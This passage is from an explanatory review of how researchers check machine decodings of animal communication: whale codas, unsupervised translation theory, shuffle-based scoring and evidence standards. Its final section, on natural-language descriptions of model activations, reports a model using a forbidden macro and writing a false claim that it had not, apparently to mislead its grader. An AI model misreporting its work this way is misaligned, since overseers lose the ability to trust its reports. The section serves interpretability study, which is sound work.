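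These are reasonable tests of imitation, but a biologist may not hear something that is obvious to a whale. Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Music of the Deep*, compared 45 of WhAM's clips with natural codas. Only 12 fell within the natural range on all the basic properties the researchers wanted to match, such as duration and noise. Even these 12 differed measurably from natural codas of similar quality. Those differences may not matter to whales, and the researchers note that matching can't remove every effect of the original recording equipment.

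In the classification tests, as the table shows, WhAM's features did very well on random splits and much worse on new dates, even though some of its training data came from the same collection of recordings, which should have helped. A high score for recognising social units is therefore weak evidence that WhAM has learned what distinguishes one family's codas from another's.

### The recording and the playback that would decide it

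To find out whether the two peaks are an effect of recording angle, researchers need to record the same coda from many directions at once. *Three-dimensional beam pattern of regular sperm whale clicks confirms bent-horn hypothesis* describes a similar study of echolocation clicks, in which researchers tagged a whale in the Ligurian Sea and circled it in a ship towing microphones. The tag recorded which way the whale was facing, so they could work out how its clicks sounded from each side.

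Recording the same codas from several directions would separate the two explanations. If the whale sets the vowel by changing the shape of an air sac, a coda that is "i" at the tag should also be "i" from the front, the side and behind. If the second peak comes from two paths interfering, the gap between the peaks should change with the angle, and some codas should be "i" from one direction and "a" from another. Another whale could then hardly rely on the difference, since the vowel it heard would depend on where it was swimming.

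A vowel that sounds the same from every direction could still be a by-product of depth or excitement. To test this, researchers would need many codas from the same whales at the same depth, and a record of what the whales were doing. If the vowel depended on what a partner had just produced, even after accounting for depth and activity, it would be more likely that whales control the vowel.

Finding out whether whales use the difference requires a playback experiment. The researchers could take a natural 1+1+3 coda and replace its clicks with clicks of the other class from the same whale, keeping the timing and loudness unchanged. They would need recordings from many whales, to avoid pseudoreplication, and a loudspeaker that reproduces frequencies between 3 and 7 kHz accurately. Since whales often answer codas with codas, the researchers could measure the replies without having to see the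 animals.

If whales consistently replied differently to the two versions, the difference would matter to them, even if the caller produced it involuntarily. If they replied the same way to both, they might still hear the difference but have no reason to answer differently.

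## Scoring a translation from its English output alone

Playing whales two versions of a coda would test only one feature of their clicks. The output of a whale-to-English translator would contain thousands of claims about meaning, too many to test one by one with playbacks, which can also harm the animals. Computer scientists working with Project CETI have therefore asked how much people could learn about a translator's accuracy just by reading its English.

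### Translating without paired texts

Programs can learn to translate between French and English from large, separate collections of text in each language, with no sentence matched to its translation. This works partly because French and English speakers write about similar things. Whales do not communicate about many of the things people write about, such as smartphones, so their translated messages would not resemble ordinary English text.

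In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues worked out when translation might be possible without ground truth. Their method needs a "prior", an estimate of how plausible each English sentence is as a translation of something a whale might say, which a language model could supply. GPT-3, an early language model, gave "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". It also gave "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of "I just ate a giant squid". When the researchers put "A sperm whale said:" before each sentence, the squid sentence became more than 5,000 times as probable as the cheeseburger one.

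The method considers every translator in some permitted family and chooses the one whose output is most plausible overall. If x₁ to x_m are the recorded messages, f(x) is a translator's English for message x, and ρ is the prior, it chooses the f that maximises

ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(x_m)).

A wrong translator can easily produce one plausible sentence, but staying plausible over thousands is much harder. Suppose a translator always turns the whale's word for "reef" into "ocean basin". "I just returned from the ocean basin" sounds fine, but a later sentence in the same translation mentions a lot of sea turtles at the basin, and turtles don't live that deep. GPT-3 gave the reef and basin versions of the opening about the same probability, but the full passage with the basin was about 1,000 times less probable than the one with the reef.

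### Why a richer language should be easier

This cross-checking works better when there is more to check. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with Welsh. Suppose all we know in English is that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat mysids (tiny crustaceans). We also have three Welsh sentences about who eats whom. With the verb left out and the eater named first, they are "siarc siarc", "siarc eog" and "eog bennog".

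There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to match the three Welsh nouns to different English ones, but only one turns all three Welsh sentences into sentences we know. "Siarc" must be "shark", because only sharks eat their own kind. "Eog" is then "salmon" and "bennog" is "herring". Without the sentence "siarc siarc", a second solution would fit equally well, in which salmon eat herring and herring eat mysids.

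The team proved a general version of this for random networks of facts. The English network has *n* concepts, each with *d* connections on average, and the animals' network covers *r* of them. The two networks agree to a degree α, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical wherever they overlap). After *m* messages, the share that the chosen translator gets wrong is, with 99% probability, at most a constant times

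(log n) / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m).

More recordings shrink the second term but not the first, which represents ambiguity that would remain even if we had heard everything the animals ever say. Only more connections or better agreement can reduce that ambiguity. If α halves, the first term quadruples, and each concept would need four times as many connections to compensate. In simulations with up to ten words, larger networks were indeed easier to translate.

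The networks are not meant as realistic models of language. The theory also assumes that someone has already turned the recordings into text and that the correct translator is in the permitted family. Finding the best translator could take an impractical amount of computation.

The biggest unknown for whales is α. A language model is trained on what people write about whales, which may have little to do with what whales tell each other. If whales mostly comment on one another's echoes, the model might give the correct English a low probability, and the method would then score a wrong translation about squid higher.

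The result is still encouraging for sperm whales if their communication system is complex. Vervet alarm calls are less promising because there are only a few of them, which gives a translator very little to cross-check, but they are also among the easiest calls to test by playback.

### Shuffling the turns

Plausible English alone does not show that a translation is right. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 to translate a Wikipedia article about a railway line in Patna from Santali, a language of India, it produced an essay about children who learn courage from wild animals. This is a hallucinated translation, meaning fluent output that does not depend on the source's content.

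Reference-free evaluation scores a translation without a correct one to compare it with, often by asking a language model how good the English looks. Paradise and colleagues found that this can give hallucinated translations high scores. On whole articles, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the much stronger GPT-5. More than 94% of both models' translations got at least 90 out of 100, but many of GPT-4o-mini's got zero when the team compared them with the real English articles.

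Their alternative, ShufflEval, scores the order of a conversation. The translator works on each turn separately, without seeing the others. A language model then acts as judge, comparing the translated turns in their true order with the same turns in a different order and choosing the one that reads more naturally. For a conversation T with *k* turns, the score is

score(T) = 1 − [1 / (k! − 1)] × Σ J(T, T′),

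where the sum runs over all k! − 1 reorderings T′, and J is 1 if the judge prefers the reordering and 0 if it prefers the true order. The score is simply the share of comparisons that the true order wins.

Suppose a translator produces three turns: (1) "Have you eaten today?", (2) "Only two squid." and (3) "Two is not enough. Dive again." These turns can be reordered in five ways, and a judge might choose as follows.

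| Reordering | How it reads | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | The objection to "two" comes before anyone has said "two" | True order |
| 2, 1, 3 | The answer comes before the question | True order |
| 2, 3, 1 | Fairly natural, since the question could open a new topic | Reordering |
| 3, 1, 2 | The conversation starts with an objection to nothing | True order |
| 3, 2, 1 | The whole exchange runs backwards | True order |

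The true order wins four of the five comparisons, so the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. One short conversation is weak evidence, so researchers would average the score over many.

Six turns can be reordered in 719 ways, so the team sampled ten reorderings at random. They had the judge make each comparison twice, swapping the order of the two versions, because some language models tend to pick whichever comes first. They dropped one model that had an order bias of 99.9%.

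### What a score of one half means

If a translator ignores the recordings and invents each turn independently, every order of its sentences is equally likely. The judge therefore picks the true order half the time on average, however fluent the sentences are. A translator that turned every call into "Hello" would also score 0.5, because all the orders would be identical.

This argument depends on translating the turns separately, because a program that saw the whole conversation could invent a coherent story and score close to 1. When GPT-3.5 translated the Santali article one paragraph at a time, it wrote about forest fires, a rebellion against the British, inequality, traditional government, a thirsty crow and a man who outwits a tiger. GPT-5's paragraphs were all about the railway, but not all of them were reliable. One described the railway minister building two roads because of the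 "Naga movement", while the English article says he revived the line for its historical importance.

A low score doesn't show that a translator is wrong, because a perfect translation can also score 0.5. Paradise and colleagues imagine a herd of cows that keep saying "I'm here. Where are you?", with one "I'm hungry" in the middle. Even if every word were translated correctly, nobody could tell the true order from a shuffled one.

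Many animal signals might work like the cows' calls. Sperm whales in the eastern Caribbean mostly use two types of coda, so a correct coda-by-coda translation could be very repetitive. The test is useful only if animals say different things in an order that matters, and that order makes sense to a judge trained on human writing.

### Rehearsing on languages with known answers

Researchers can test the scoring method on languages they can translate. Paradise and colleagues had 15 language models translate ten Wikipedia articles from each of ten languages with little online text. GPT-5 was the judge. On real English articles, it distinguished the true paragraph order from a shuffled one 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5. To get reference scores for checking the method, the team had GPT-4 compare each translation with the English version of the article and mark it out of 100.

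The team also had GPT-5 invent ten languages for alien species, to imitate the large difference between animal signals and English. Speakers of one language, Sidiku, split into as many as 64 pieces of stone that share a single mind, and their sentences are chords spread out in space.

The table shows the correlation between the shuffle scores and the marks based on the answer key, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The 95% ranges are rough estimates worked out from the number of translators or languages.

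| What the team compared | Real languages | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Single translated articles | 0.54 | – |
| Translators, averaged over texts | 0.96 (0.88 to 0.99) | 0.78 (0.40 to 0.93) |
| Languages, averaged over translators | 0.86 (0.50 to 0.97) | 0.94 (0.76 to 0.99) |

For a single article, the shuffle score accounts for only about 29% of the variation in quality (0.54² ≈ 0.29). Averaging over many articles removes much of the noise, some of which comes from sampling only ten reorderings and from English articles that aren't exact translations. So the method seems good at ranking translators over many texts but poor at judging any one translation. The ranges are probably too narrow, since all the translators came from OpenAI and are unlikely to be independent.

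The invented languages are an easier test than animal communication, because the prompts gave the translators a full description of each language and its speakers' culture, between about 67,000 and 88,000 characters long. No such description exists for sperm whale communication. GPT-5 also wrote the texts and their English versions, translated them and judged the results, so the aliens' conversations were ones that GPT-5 would judge natural. The experiment is evidence that the scoring can work on strange subject matter, but not that anyone could translate a strange language without a description of it.

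Both rehearsals have a more serious problem. When a weak language model translates Santali, its mistakes differ from one paragraph to the next, so the paragraphs no longer follow from one another. The shuffle test is very good at catching these mistakes. An animal translator might instead make the same mistake every time.

### Two wrong translators that would pass

A translator could be right about everything except that it always swaps "squid" and "octopus". In the three-turn example, the reply would become "Only two octopus", but the judge would have the same reasons as before to choose the true order, so the score would stay at 0.8.

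Consistently swapping two words lowers the score only if it breaks a link between turns. Swapping "eaten" and "slept" probably would, because "Only two squid" is a strange answer to "Have you slept today?" Goldwasser and colleagues call swaps that don't lower the score "plausible ambiguities" and give "left" and "right" as an example. They also suggest that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

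Researchers couldn't tell from the English alone whether a translator had swapped "left" and "right", but they could find out by watching which way the whales turn.

Suppose a translator detects only how excited the caller sounds. It translates calm calls as "All quiet here", livelier ones as "Something is moving below us" and the most excited as "Shark! Swim!" If a squabble over food gets steadily more heated, the output reads like the approach of a shark, even though no shark is present. A judge would very probably prefer the true order to every reordering, so the score would be close to 1.

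That score would be evidence that the output depends on a feature of the calls that changes over time. It would support the claim that the calls carry information, but not that they are about sharks. The feature might not come from the animal's behaviour. If a whale is swimming away from the microphone, its clicks get fainter, and a translator that responded to loudness could also turn that into an orderly story.

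The trick works only if excitement usually changes in the direction the judge expects. If squabbles calmed down as often as they escalated, and the judge always preferred rising alarm, the scores would average about 0.5. Researchers could also guard against the trick by swapping only turns that are similar in loudness and excitement. The shark story would then lose its advantage, but a translator that had picked up on the content should keep some of its advantage.

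Paradise and colleagues acknowledge a simpler version of this problem. If every turn began with a number and the numbers rose, a translator that got only the numbers right could score perfectly. They reply that anyone who read the translations would notice. Readers would notice that error, but not the one in the shark story, which looks just like a successful translation. The team also suggests using the score to help train translators, which would make the problem worse because training would reward any shortcut that raised the score.

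### Are recordings a better buy than experiments?

Paradise and colleagues also offer a theorem to support the idea that early research can proceed without interaction. It compares two ways of choosing a translator from the same family, one using *n* interactive experiments and the other using only recordings. A "loss" between 0 and 1 measures how bad a translator is, and for ShufflEval it is 1 minus the score.

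Suppose that one recording costs a fraction ε of what an experiment costs, and that the team using recordings spends only 1/*c* of the other team's budget. Let *b* be the number of bits each experiment supplies about which translator to choose. If every experiment ruled out half of the remaining translators, *b* would be 1. Then, with at least 99% probability, the loss of the translator chosen from recordings exceeds that of the one chosen by experiment by at most

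√(εc × (3b/2 + 10/n)).

In the paper's example, an experiment costs as much as 2,400 recordings and the recording team has a quarter of the budget. If the other team runs 100 experiments, a quarter of its budget buys 60,000 recordings. With b = 1, the gap is at most

√((4 / 2,400) × (1.5 + 0.1)) ≈ 0.05.

That is a small sacrifice for saving three quarters of the money and leaving the animals alone. But the limit depends heavily on how cheap recordings are compared with experiments. If an experiment cost only as much as 100 recordings, the limit would rise to about 0.25, half the distance between guessing and a perfect shuffle score. The theorem also assumes that the recordings are independent. Sixty thousand exchanges among the same few whale families would not be independent, just as 38 broadcasts of one whup are not 38 independent tests.

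The most important assumption is that the loss already measures what matters. The translator that swaps "squid" and "octopus" has the same shuffle loss as the correct one, so scoring more recordings this way could not distinguish them. Seeing what the whales had just eaten might distinguish them in an afternoon. The theorem's loss can include such observations, and the team recommends adding them when the shuffle test is inadequate, but the experiments used order alone. The researchers also list cases where interaction may be especially valuable, including fine distinctions and questions about what would have happened otherwise. Those cases include much of what biologists want to know about meaning.

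According to Atmos' *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?*, Project CETI's scientists still hope to use playback as well, to test hypotheses on whales with artificial codas from WhAM.

### Translating signals that machines invented

Machine translators of animal communication will have to learn without paired texts or a dictionary. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried translating this way on signals whose subject they knew. They trained pairs of AI agents to play a game in which one agent sees a picture and sends a message of six symbols, with no preset meanings, and the other uses the message to pick out the picture from ten candidates. After training, the second agent chose correctly 71% to 80% of the time, depending on the version of the game, compared with 14% for untrained agents.

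The team then trained a translator on the agents' messages and on English captions, without pairing the messages with the captions. People had written five captions for each picture, so the researchers could score the translations against them afterwards. They used several measures, including BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on the short runs of words it shares with the human captions.

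The average BLEU scores for the four versions of the game ranged from 6.1 to 9.2. These are low, but the same method scored only 5.7 on real Chinese captions. Messages from untrained agents, which contained nothing to translate, scored 0.07. This is a useful null control, but it is easy to beat, because a fluent caption for the wrong picture would probably share stock phrases such as "a man sitting on" with the right one. Scoring each translation against the captions of a different picture would be a stricter test.

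Another measure, which compares the English directly with the picture, suggests more modest success. Human captions scored 0.29, and translations of the untrained agents' messages scored 0.15. Translations of the trained agents' messages scored between 0.18 and 0.19, less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to the human one. These translations often got the main subject right but invented details. One added "and a mouse" to a picture that contained no mouse, an error that nobody could have caught from the English alone. The translator may have added the phrase because it had learned how long a caption usually is.

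The game with the most varied messages had the lowest BLEU score, although Levy and colleagues had expected more demanding games to produce richer messages that were easier to translate. This counts slightly against the idea that richer signals are easier to translate, but variety is not quite the same as richness in the theorem's sense. Agents might send varied messages because they have several ways of saying the same thing, which would give a translator more to learn without giving it more to cross-check. The comparison also covered only four kinds of game, with three invented languages translated from each.

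The translator's English captions described the same collection of pictures that the agents were discussing, a large advantage that a whale translator would lack. Even so, its translations were rough. A useful follow-up experiment would use captions of unrelated pictures and let the agents take turns, so that researchers could compare shuffle scores with the real answers.

### Scoring grammar without an answer key

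A related proposal concerns the structure of animal sequences rather than their meaning. A parser is a program that links the words of a sentence to show which depend on which. The links form a tree, so a sentence of *n* words has *n* − 1 links. Linguists can score an English parser against trees drawn by experts, but nobody knows the correct tree for a sequence of chimpanzee calls, or whether there is one.

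Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hobaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences*, argue that a parser's accuracy must be high for many primates anyway, because their sequences are so short. Consider a parser that picks a tree at random. With two calls there is only one possible tree, so it is always right. With three calls there are three possible trees of two links each. The parser picks the correct tree a third of the time and otherwise gets one link right, so on average it gets

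(1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1) / 2 = 2/3

of the links right. In general the figure is 2/*n*, so it is one half for four calls.

Across real sequences of at least two units, a random parser would get an average of 51% of the links right for geladas, a kind of monkey, and 79% for chimpanzee calls. For human languages it would get about 28% in sentences of up to ten words and 13% in sentences of any length. The researchers reason that a parser that exploits patterns in the sequences should do better than a random one, so these figures are a minimum for its accuracy.

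The calculation is correct, but a high score mainly means that the sequences are too short for a parser to get much wrong. In 13 of the 31 primate species the team considered, no recorded sequence has more than two units, so every parser scores 100%. Without the two-unit sequences, the score for chimpanzee calls falls from 79% to 57%. The formula uses only the lengths of the sequences, so recordings of coughing fits, cut into sequences of the same lengths, would also score 79% if one assumed that each fit had a correct tree. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues make that assumption for the primates, and the score does not test it.

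They propose a separate check that a parser has found real structure. The calls it links should predict each other better than the calls linked by the same parser trained on shuffled sequences. Passing would show that the order of the calls is not random, but calls can predict each other without belonging together in a tree. A parser that passes could also do worse than random guessing, the supposed minimum. For example, suppose the correct tree for four calls joins each call to the next. A parser that joins the first to the third, the first to the fourth and the second to the fourth gets every link wrong, while random guessing would get half of them right on average.

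## What each check rules out, compared across the cases

Every check described so far lets some wrong answers through. For each case, the table lists the claims researchers tested, the main test they used, and an error that test could miss. "Part of meaning" indicates that an experiment counted against at least one rival translation but did not narrow the options to one.

| Case | Claims tested | Main checks | Error that could still pass |
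|---|---|---|---|
| Vervet alarm calls | Use, part of meaning | Playback with no predator around | Reading a call as "leopard" when it means "climb" |
| Honeybee dance | All four | Dances that pointed away from the food | Assuming that followers use the part of the dance that reflects food quality |
| Fruit bat calls | Pattern, information | Prediction on calls kept out of training | Crediting bats with information they ignore |
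| Elephant rumbles | Information, use | Prediction, then playback matched by caller | Taking a tone of voice for a name |
| Marmoset calls | Information, use | Prediction on new sessions, then playback | Taking adjustment to a partner for a name |
| Dolphin whistle NSWA | Use | Playback filmed by drone | Taking flight from a loud noise for alarm |
| Humpback "whup" | Use | One recording played to one whale | Taking curiosity for a greeting |
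| Zebra finch calls | Pattern, use, part of meaning | Mistakes in a sorting task | Taking a similarity in sound that people missed for a shared meaning |
| Japanese tit snake alarm | Use, part of meaning | A stick that moved like a snake or did not | Taking readiness to approach anything that slithers for an image of a snake |
| Sperm whale "vowels" | Pattern | Comparison across whales, depths and tags | Taking a by-product of depth or excitement for a signal |
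| Translations scored by shuffling | Whether the English depends on the source | A judge's preference for the true order | The same wrong word every time |

In the four animal cases that reach meaning, people had worked out the categories by watching the animals. Where a program found the pattern, as with the elephants and marmosets, the tests have not gone beyond use. That is partly because the work is newer, but *The Critical Human Elements in Using Artificial Intelligence in Comparative Cognition Studies* gives another reason. Casey and Reichmuth's group consulted Earth Species Project about tens of thousands of overlapping common dolphin whistles. Software could help separate, measure and sort the whistles, but it could not help with their meaning because nobody knew which dolphins were in the group or what they were doing.

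### Errors that recur

Most of the errors in these cases are recording artefacts, confounded labels, responses without content, or translations that are coherent but wrong.

A recording artefact comes from the equipment, the place or the processing. The chiffchaff classifier that could identify a bird from its silences had learned one. The neural networks in *Searching for separation between frequency-modulated calls of blue and fin whales* may have learned another, since they took in the full range of frequencies in each clip, including the background. The researchers acknowledge that part of the separation they found may reflect the recording sites. Playback doesn't necessarily expose this error, because a loudspeaker reproduces the background along with the call.

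*Vocal encoding of heritable sociability prevails over emotions in sheep bleats* gives an example of a confounded label. A classifier could tell a lamb's genetic line from the bleats it made when isolated, even on calls outside the training set (p = 0.001). But each lamb belongs to only one line, so the classifier could have identified the line by recognising the lamb. When the researchers controlled for identity, the result weakened to p = 0.08, though one line still stood out. This kind of error can be large. *UniqueShip* (2026) reports that overlap between training and test data, such as recordings of the same ship in both, had inflated the accuracy of ship classifiers by 10 to 48 percentage points.

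Wrong labels can also raise a program's measured accuracy. If observers infer the label partly from the signal, the program can score well by learning the observers' habits. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), an analysis of attempts to detect lies from people's words, estimates that unverifiable labels may raise reported accuracy by 5.7 points, though possibly for a different reason.

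When a call draws a response but its content is unknown, the response shows little more than that the animal noticed something, as with the humpback Twain. Other calls, like the chimpanzee's "stay put", have content but produce no visible response. The toddler study suggests sometimes measuring nervous system activity as well, according to Hayadan, and that might help with such calls.

No existing animal translator is good enough to produce a consistent but wrong translation of a whole conversation. Von Frisch's mistaken rule about nectar and pollen was a smaller error of this kind, made without any machine. Watching more dances in the same garden would only have made him more confident in the rule.

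### Why some cases are easier to check

The bee experiments got furthest, largely because food has a location that researchers can measure and change. Predators are nearly as easy to work with, and Suzuki could present tits with a crude imitation of one. For elephants and marmosets, researchers can establish who the listener is, but that doesn't establish whether the call refers to her. For codas, they don't yet have a candidate referent to measure.

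The animals also differ in how often people can test them. Each zebra finch heard about 6,100 playbacks, while each elephant heard two and Twain took part in one exchange. But more trials with the same animals can't replace trials with more animals. In *UniqueShip*, doubling the number of vessels in the training data raised accuracy by 2.4 to 2.6 points, while doubling the hours of audio raised it by only 0.8 to 1.3. The same probably holds for animals, since a new individual adds more variety than another hour of audio from a familiar one.

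Captive animals allow experiments that would be very hard at sea. *Leveraging AI-powered interactive playbacks to decipher rules of communication in zebra finches* (2026) describes a generative model that responded to finches' calls in real time. The finches' calls had key features of natural exchanges when the birds interacted with the model, but not when they heard playbacks that did not respond to them. The researchers then disabled parts of the model and found that the timing and structure of its calls contributed differently. This is good evidence that finches use both timing and structure, but it does not show what the calls mean.

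A test is also more convincing when researchers fix their prediction beforehand. Salis and colleagues describe playback as a two-step process in which observation suggests a meaning and an experiment then tests whether animals respond as that meaning predicts. Playbacks to Torresian crows supported the proposed meanings of their contact, begging and "flee" calls, but the crows did not approach when they heard a supposed call to mob a predator. That failure makes the successes more believable because it shows that the test could contradict a proposed meaning. The humpback team, by contrast, chose its analyses after the event, and almost any response would fit the idea that the dolphin whistle NSWB is a "query".

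*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) uses the history of attempts to teach apes language to advise researchers studying scheming by AI models. It recommends that researchers who present a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred. It also suggests registering analyses in advance and adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together. The dispute over coda vowels seems well suited to such a collaboration, since both sides could agree beforehand on what recordings from several angles should show.

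### When a second check adds nothing

Suppose researchers propose 1,000 decodings, 10% of them are right, and 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones pass a check. Then 90 of the 100 right decodings pass, along with 270 of the 900 wrong ones. A decoding that passes therefore has a 90/360, or 25%, chance of being right.

If a second check is independent of the first, 81 of those 90 right decodings pass it and so do 81 of the 270 wrong ones, which raises the chance to 50%. A third independent pass raises it to 75%. In general, after *k* independent passes,

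odds of being right = (1/9) × (0.9/0.3)ᵏ = 3ᵏ/9.

But the 270 wrong decodings may have passed for a systematic reason, such as a confound in the recordings. If the later checks have the same flaw and the same 360 decodings pass every time, the chance that a passing decoding is right stays at 25%. The middle column of the table shows a case in between, which assumes that a wrong decoding that has passed every check so far has a 60% chance of passing the next one.

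| Checks passed | Independent checks | Partly shared flaw | Same flaw throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 43% | 25% |

Passing one demanding check can support a decoding as much as passing several ordinary ones. If only 3% of wrong decodings passed, a single pass would raise the chance that the decoding is right from 10% to 77%, slightly more than three independent ordinary passes would. The bee decoding passed a check of this sort when the bees flew to an empty piece of ground, because very few rival theories predicted that they would go there.

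These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any animal, but the effect of a shared flaw is real. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that false descriptions of a neural network's activity satisfied a checker trained alongside the program that wrote them, but mostly failed with one trained separately.

### How independent were the checks on elephants and whales?

The elephant study had two main checks, the random forest and the playback. The random forest might have been recognising callers, but the playback compared calls from the same caller, so it did not share that weakness. The two checks were close to independent tests of the claim that rumbles contain something specific to the listener and that elephants use it.

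The random forest and the playback were not independent checks of the claim that elephant rumbles contain names. If a mother uses a more anxious tone with one daughter, the forest could learn to detect that tone and the daughter could learn to respond to it. Both checks would then pass because of the tone, even if the rumbles contained no names, and the playback would add little evidence for names. Whether two checks are independent depends on the rival explanation being considered, so a single study can support one claim well and a more ambitious claim poorly.

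Sperm whale vowels have passed more checks than elephant names, but the checks overlap more. The vowel class usually stays the same within a coda, both classes occurred in all ten whales in the main analysis, the classes survived a critic's reanalysis, and they are related to the coda's type and duration. All four results could also occur if a whale's nose changed shape involuntarily with depth, air supply or excitement. Together, they are therefore only slightly better evidence that whales control the vowel than one of them alone.

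The second tag, on Sally, independently tested whether the vowel depends on where the tag sits. It couldn't show whether the whale controls the change, because it would have recorded an involuntary change just as well as the first tag did. The best independent evidence for control comes from one whale's rising and falling codas in a single dive. There are only a few such examples, so collecting more would probably be more useful than finding the two classes in another thousand codas.

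### Proposed standards of evidence

Several recent papers propose standards for this kind of research, but each covers only some of the four claims. In *Twelve quick tips for applying deep learning to animal sounds*, Ghani, Baier and colleagues (2026) advise testing programs on recordings from places or periods absent from the training data, and using balanced accuracy. They also warn that a large pretrained model may have been trained on the public recordings a team uses to test it. *Hierarchical Acoustic Encoding Distress in Pigs* argues for keeping all of an animal's calls in either the training set or the test set, not both. *Design Patterns for the Development and Implementation of Bioacoustic Deep Learning Recognizers* adds that using the test data to choose a program's settings inflates its score.

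By these rules, the fruit bat program would need a new test on unfamiliar bats. The software check on the coda vowels would also be weaker evidence, because the team had tuned it to the human labels. The rules are sensible, but they deal with recording artefacts and confounded labels, so a team could follow all of them and still find a difference that the animals ignore.

Moore (2025), in *What Needs to be Known*, gets closer to use. Moore lists seven things to establish before comparing an animal's signals with speech:

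1. how many ways the vocal apparatus can vary
2. how many of these the animal controls independently
3. how the environment affects the sound
4. whether listeners can perceive the differences
5. whether the sounds contrast, as speech sounds do when they distinguish words
6. whether the signals combine
7. how much information they carry per second

Coda vowels clearly fall short on control, perception and contrast. Moore calls the seven criteria the minimum, which seems right for a comparison with speech. Meeting them isn't enough for a translation, because researchers could establish all seven without knowing what any call means.

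The questions about environment and perception deserve more attention than they usually get, because a microphone on the caller's back can record details that never reach a listener. Tolkova, Klinck and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, communication, and individual identification with deep audio embeddings*, estimated the size of this gap from 234 recordings of 11 North Atlantic right whales. Their program needed a call to stand out from the background by at least 7 decibels more to identify the caller than to detect the call at all. If sound spreads equally in all directions, then

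range for identifying the caller / range for detecting the call = 10^(−7/20) ≈ 0.45.

A whale that could just hear a call from a kilometre away would have to be within about 450 metres to know who was calling. The program is only a stand-in for a whale's hearing, as Tolkova and colleagues acknowledge, so the true figure could be quite different.

Salis and colleagues discuss a proposal for identifying meaning without playback. Researchers list the circumstances in which an animal gives a call, and treat those that occur more often than expected by chance as the call's meaning. One study of bonobos used 336 possible circumstances. If a team tested that many separately at the usual 5% threshold, about 17 would appear linked to any given call by chance, and Salis and colleagues warn that long lists can include irrelevant items. A more basic problem is that a reliable link between a call and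 a situation is evidence only that the call carries information, and the fruit bat study already had that evidence. The method is useful for suggesting meanings, especially in animals with too many calls to test one by one, but it can't replace a test of how listeners respond.

Animal researchers could borrow from a checklist for AI research. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) asks researchers to state the level of evidence for each headline claim (behavioural, functional or causal), to list alternative explanations beforehand, and to report which of them remain plausible. It also asks for negative controls that resemble the target but aren't examples of it. Fischer's group did something similar when it added calls from fights to the vervet alarm calls it analysed. An elephant study that followed the checklist would claim that listeners use something in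 the rumbles, and would list tone of voice as an alternative explanation that remains plausible.

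## Machine descriptions of a neural network's internal states

Researchers have also begun to translate the internal activity of language models into English, again with no correct translation to check the result against. A language model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, then turns those numbers into new words. These numbers are called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). They determine what the model writes, but people can't read them directly.

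The translations matter because a model's output may leave out something that influenced it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's checks on its model Claude Mythos Preview before release. The model had instructions to complete a task without macros, which are reusable pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. According to English descriptions of its activations, the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the task. The model's output did not mention this intent. Another language model wrote the descriptions, so people need a way to check whether they are true.

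### How machines describe activations

One method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks each activation into a few parts taken from a large stock of "features":

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

Here x is the activation, each d is the direction of one feature, and nearly all the z's are zero. There are often tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe how a language model instead reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "economic development" (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). To score the label, researchers test whether a language model can use it to pick out where the feature is active.

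An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, inserted the activations into the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers, including the instructions the other model had received and the words that came next in a text.

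A natural language autoencoder, which produced the descriptions of the macro trick, needs no questions. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, measured by

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

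The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

### Why rebuilding the activation is not enough

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. If a verbalizer always swapped "squid" and "octopus", like the translator that passes the shuffle test, a reconstructor that had learned to swap them back would reconstruct the activation just as accurately.

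Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words. These tests would miss a consistent swap of one word for another, because the swap would carry over into the French. Such a swap is unlikely to arise by itself, since both programs start as copies of a language model that already uses "squid" correctly, but the reward would not remove it if it did.

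Other evidence also shows that a description can identify an activation without capturing all the information in it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple classifiers applied directly to the activations still sorted them into categories better than the system did. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that with longer training the descriptions became worse at revealing how a model did mathematics problems and when a book was written, even as the activations rebuilt from them became more accurate.

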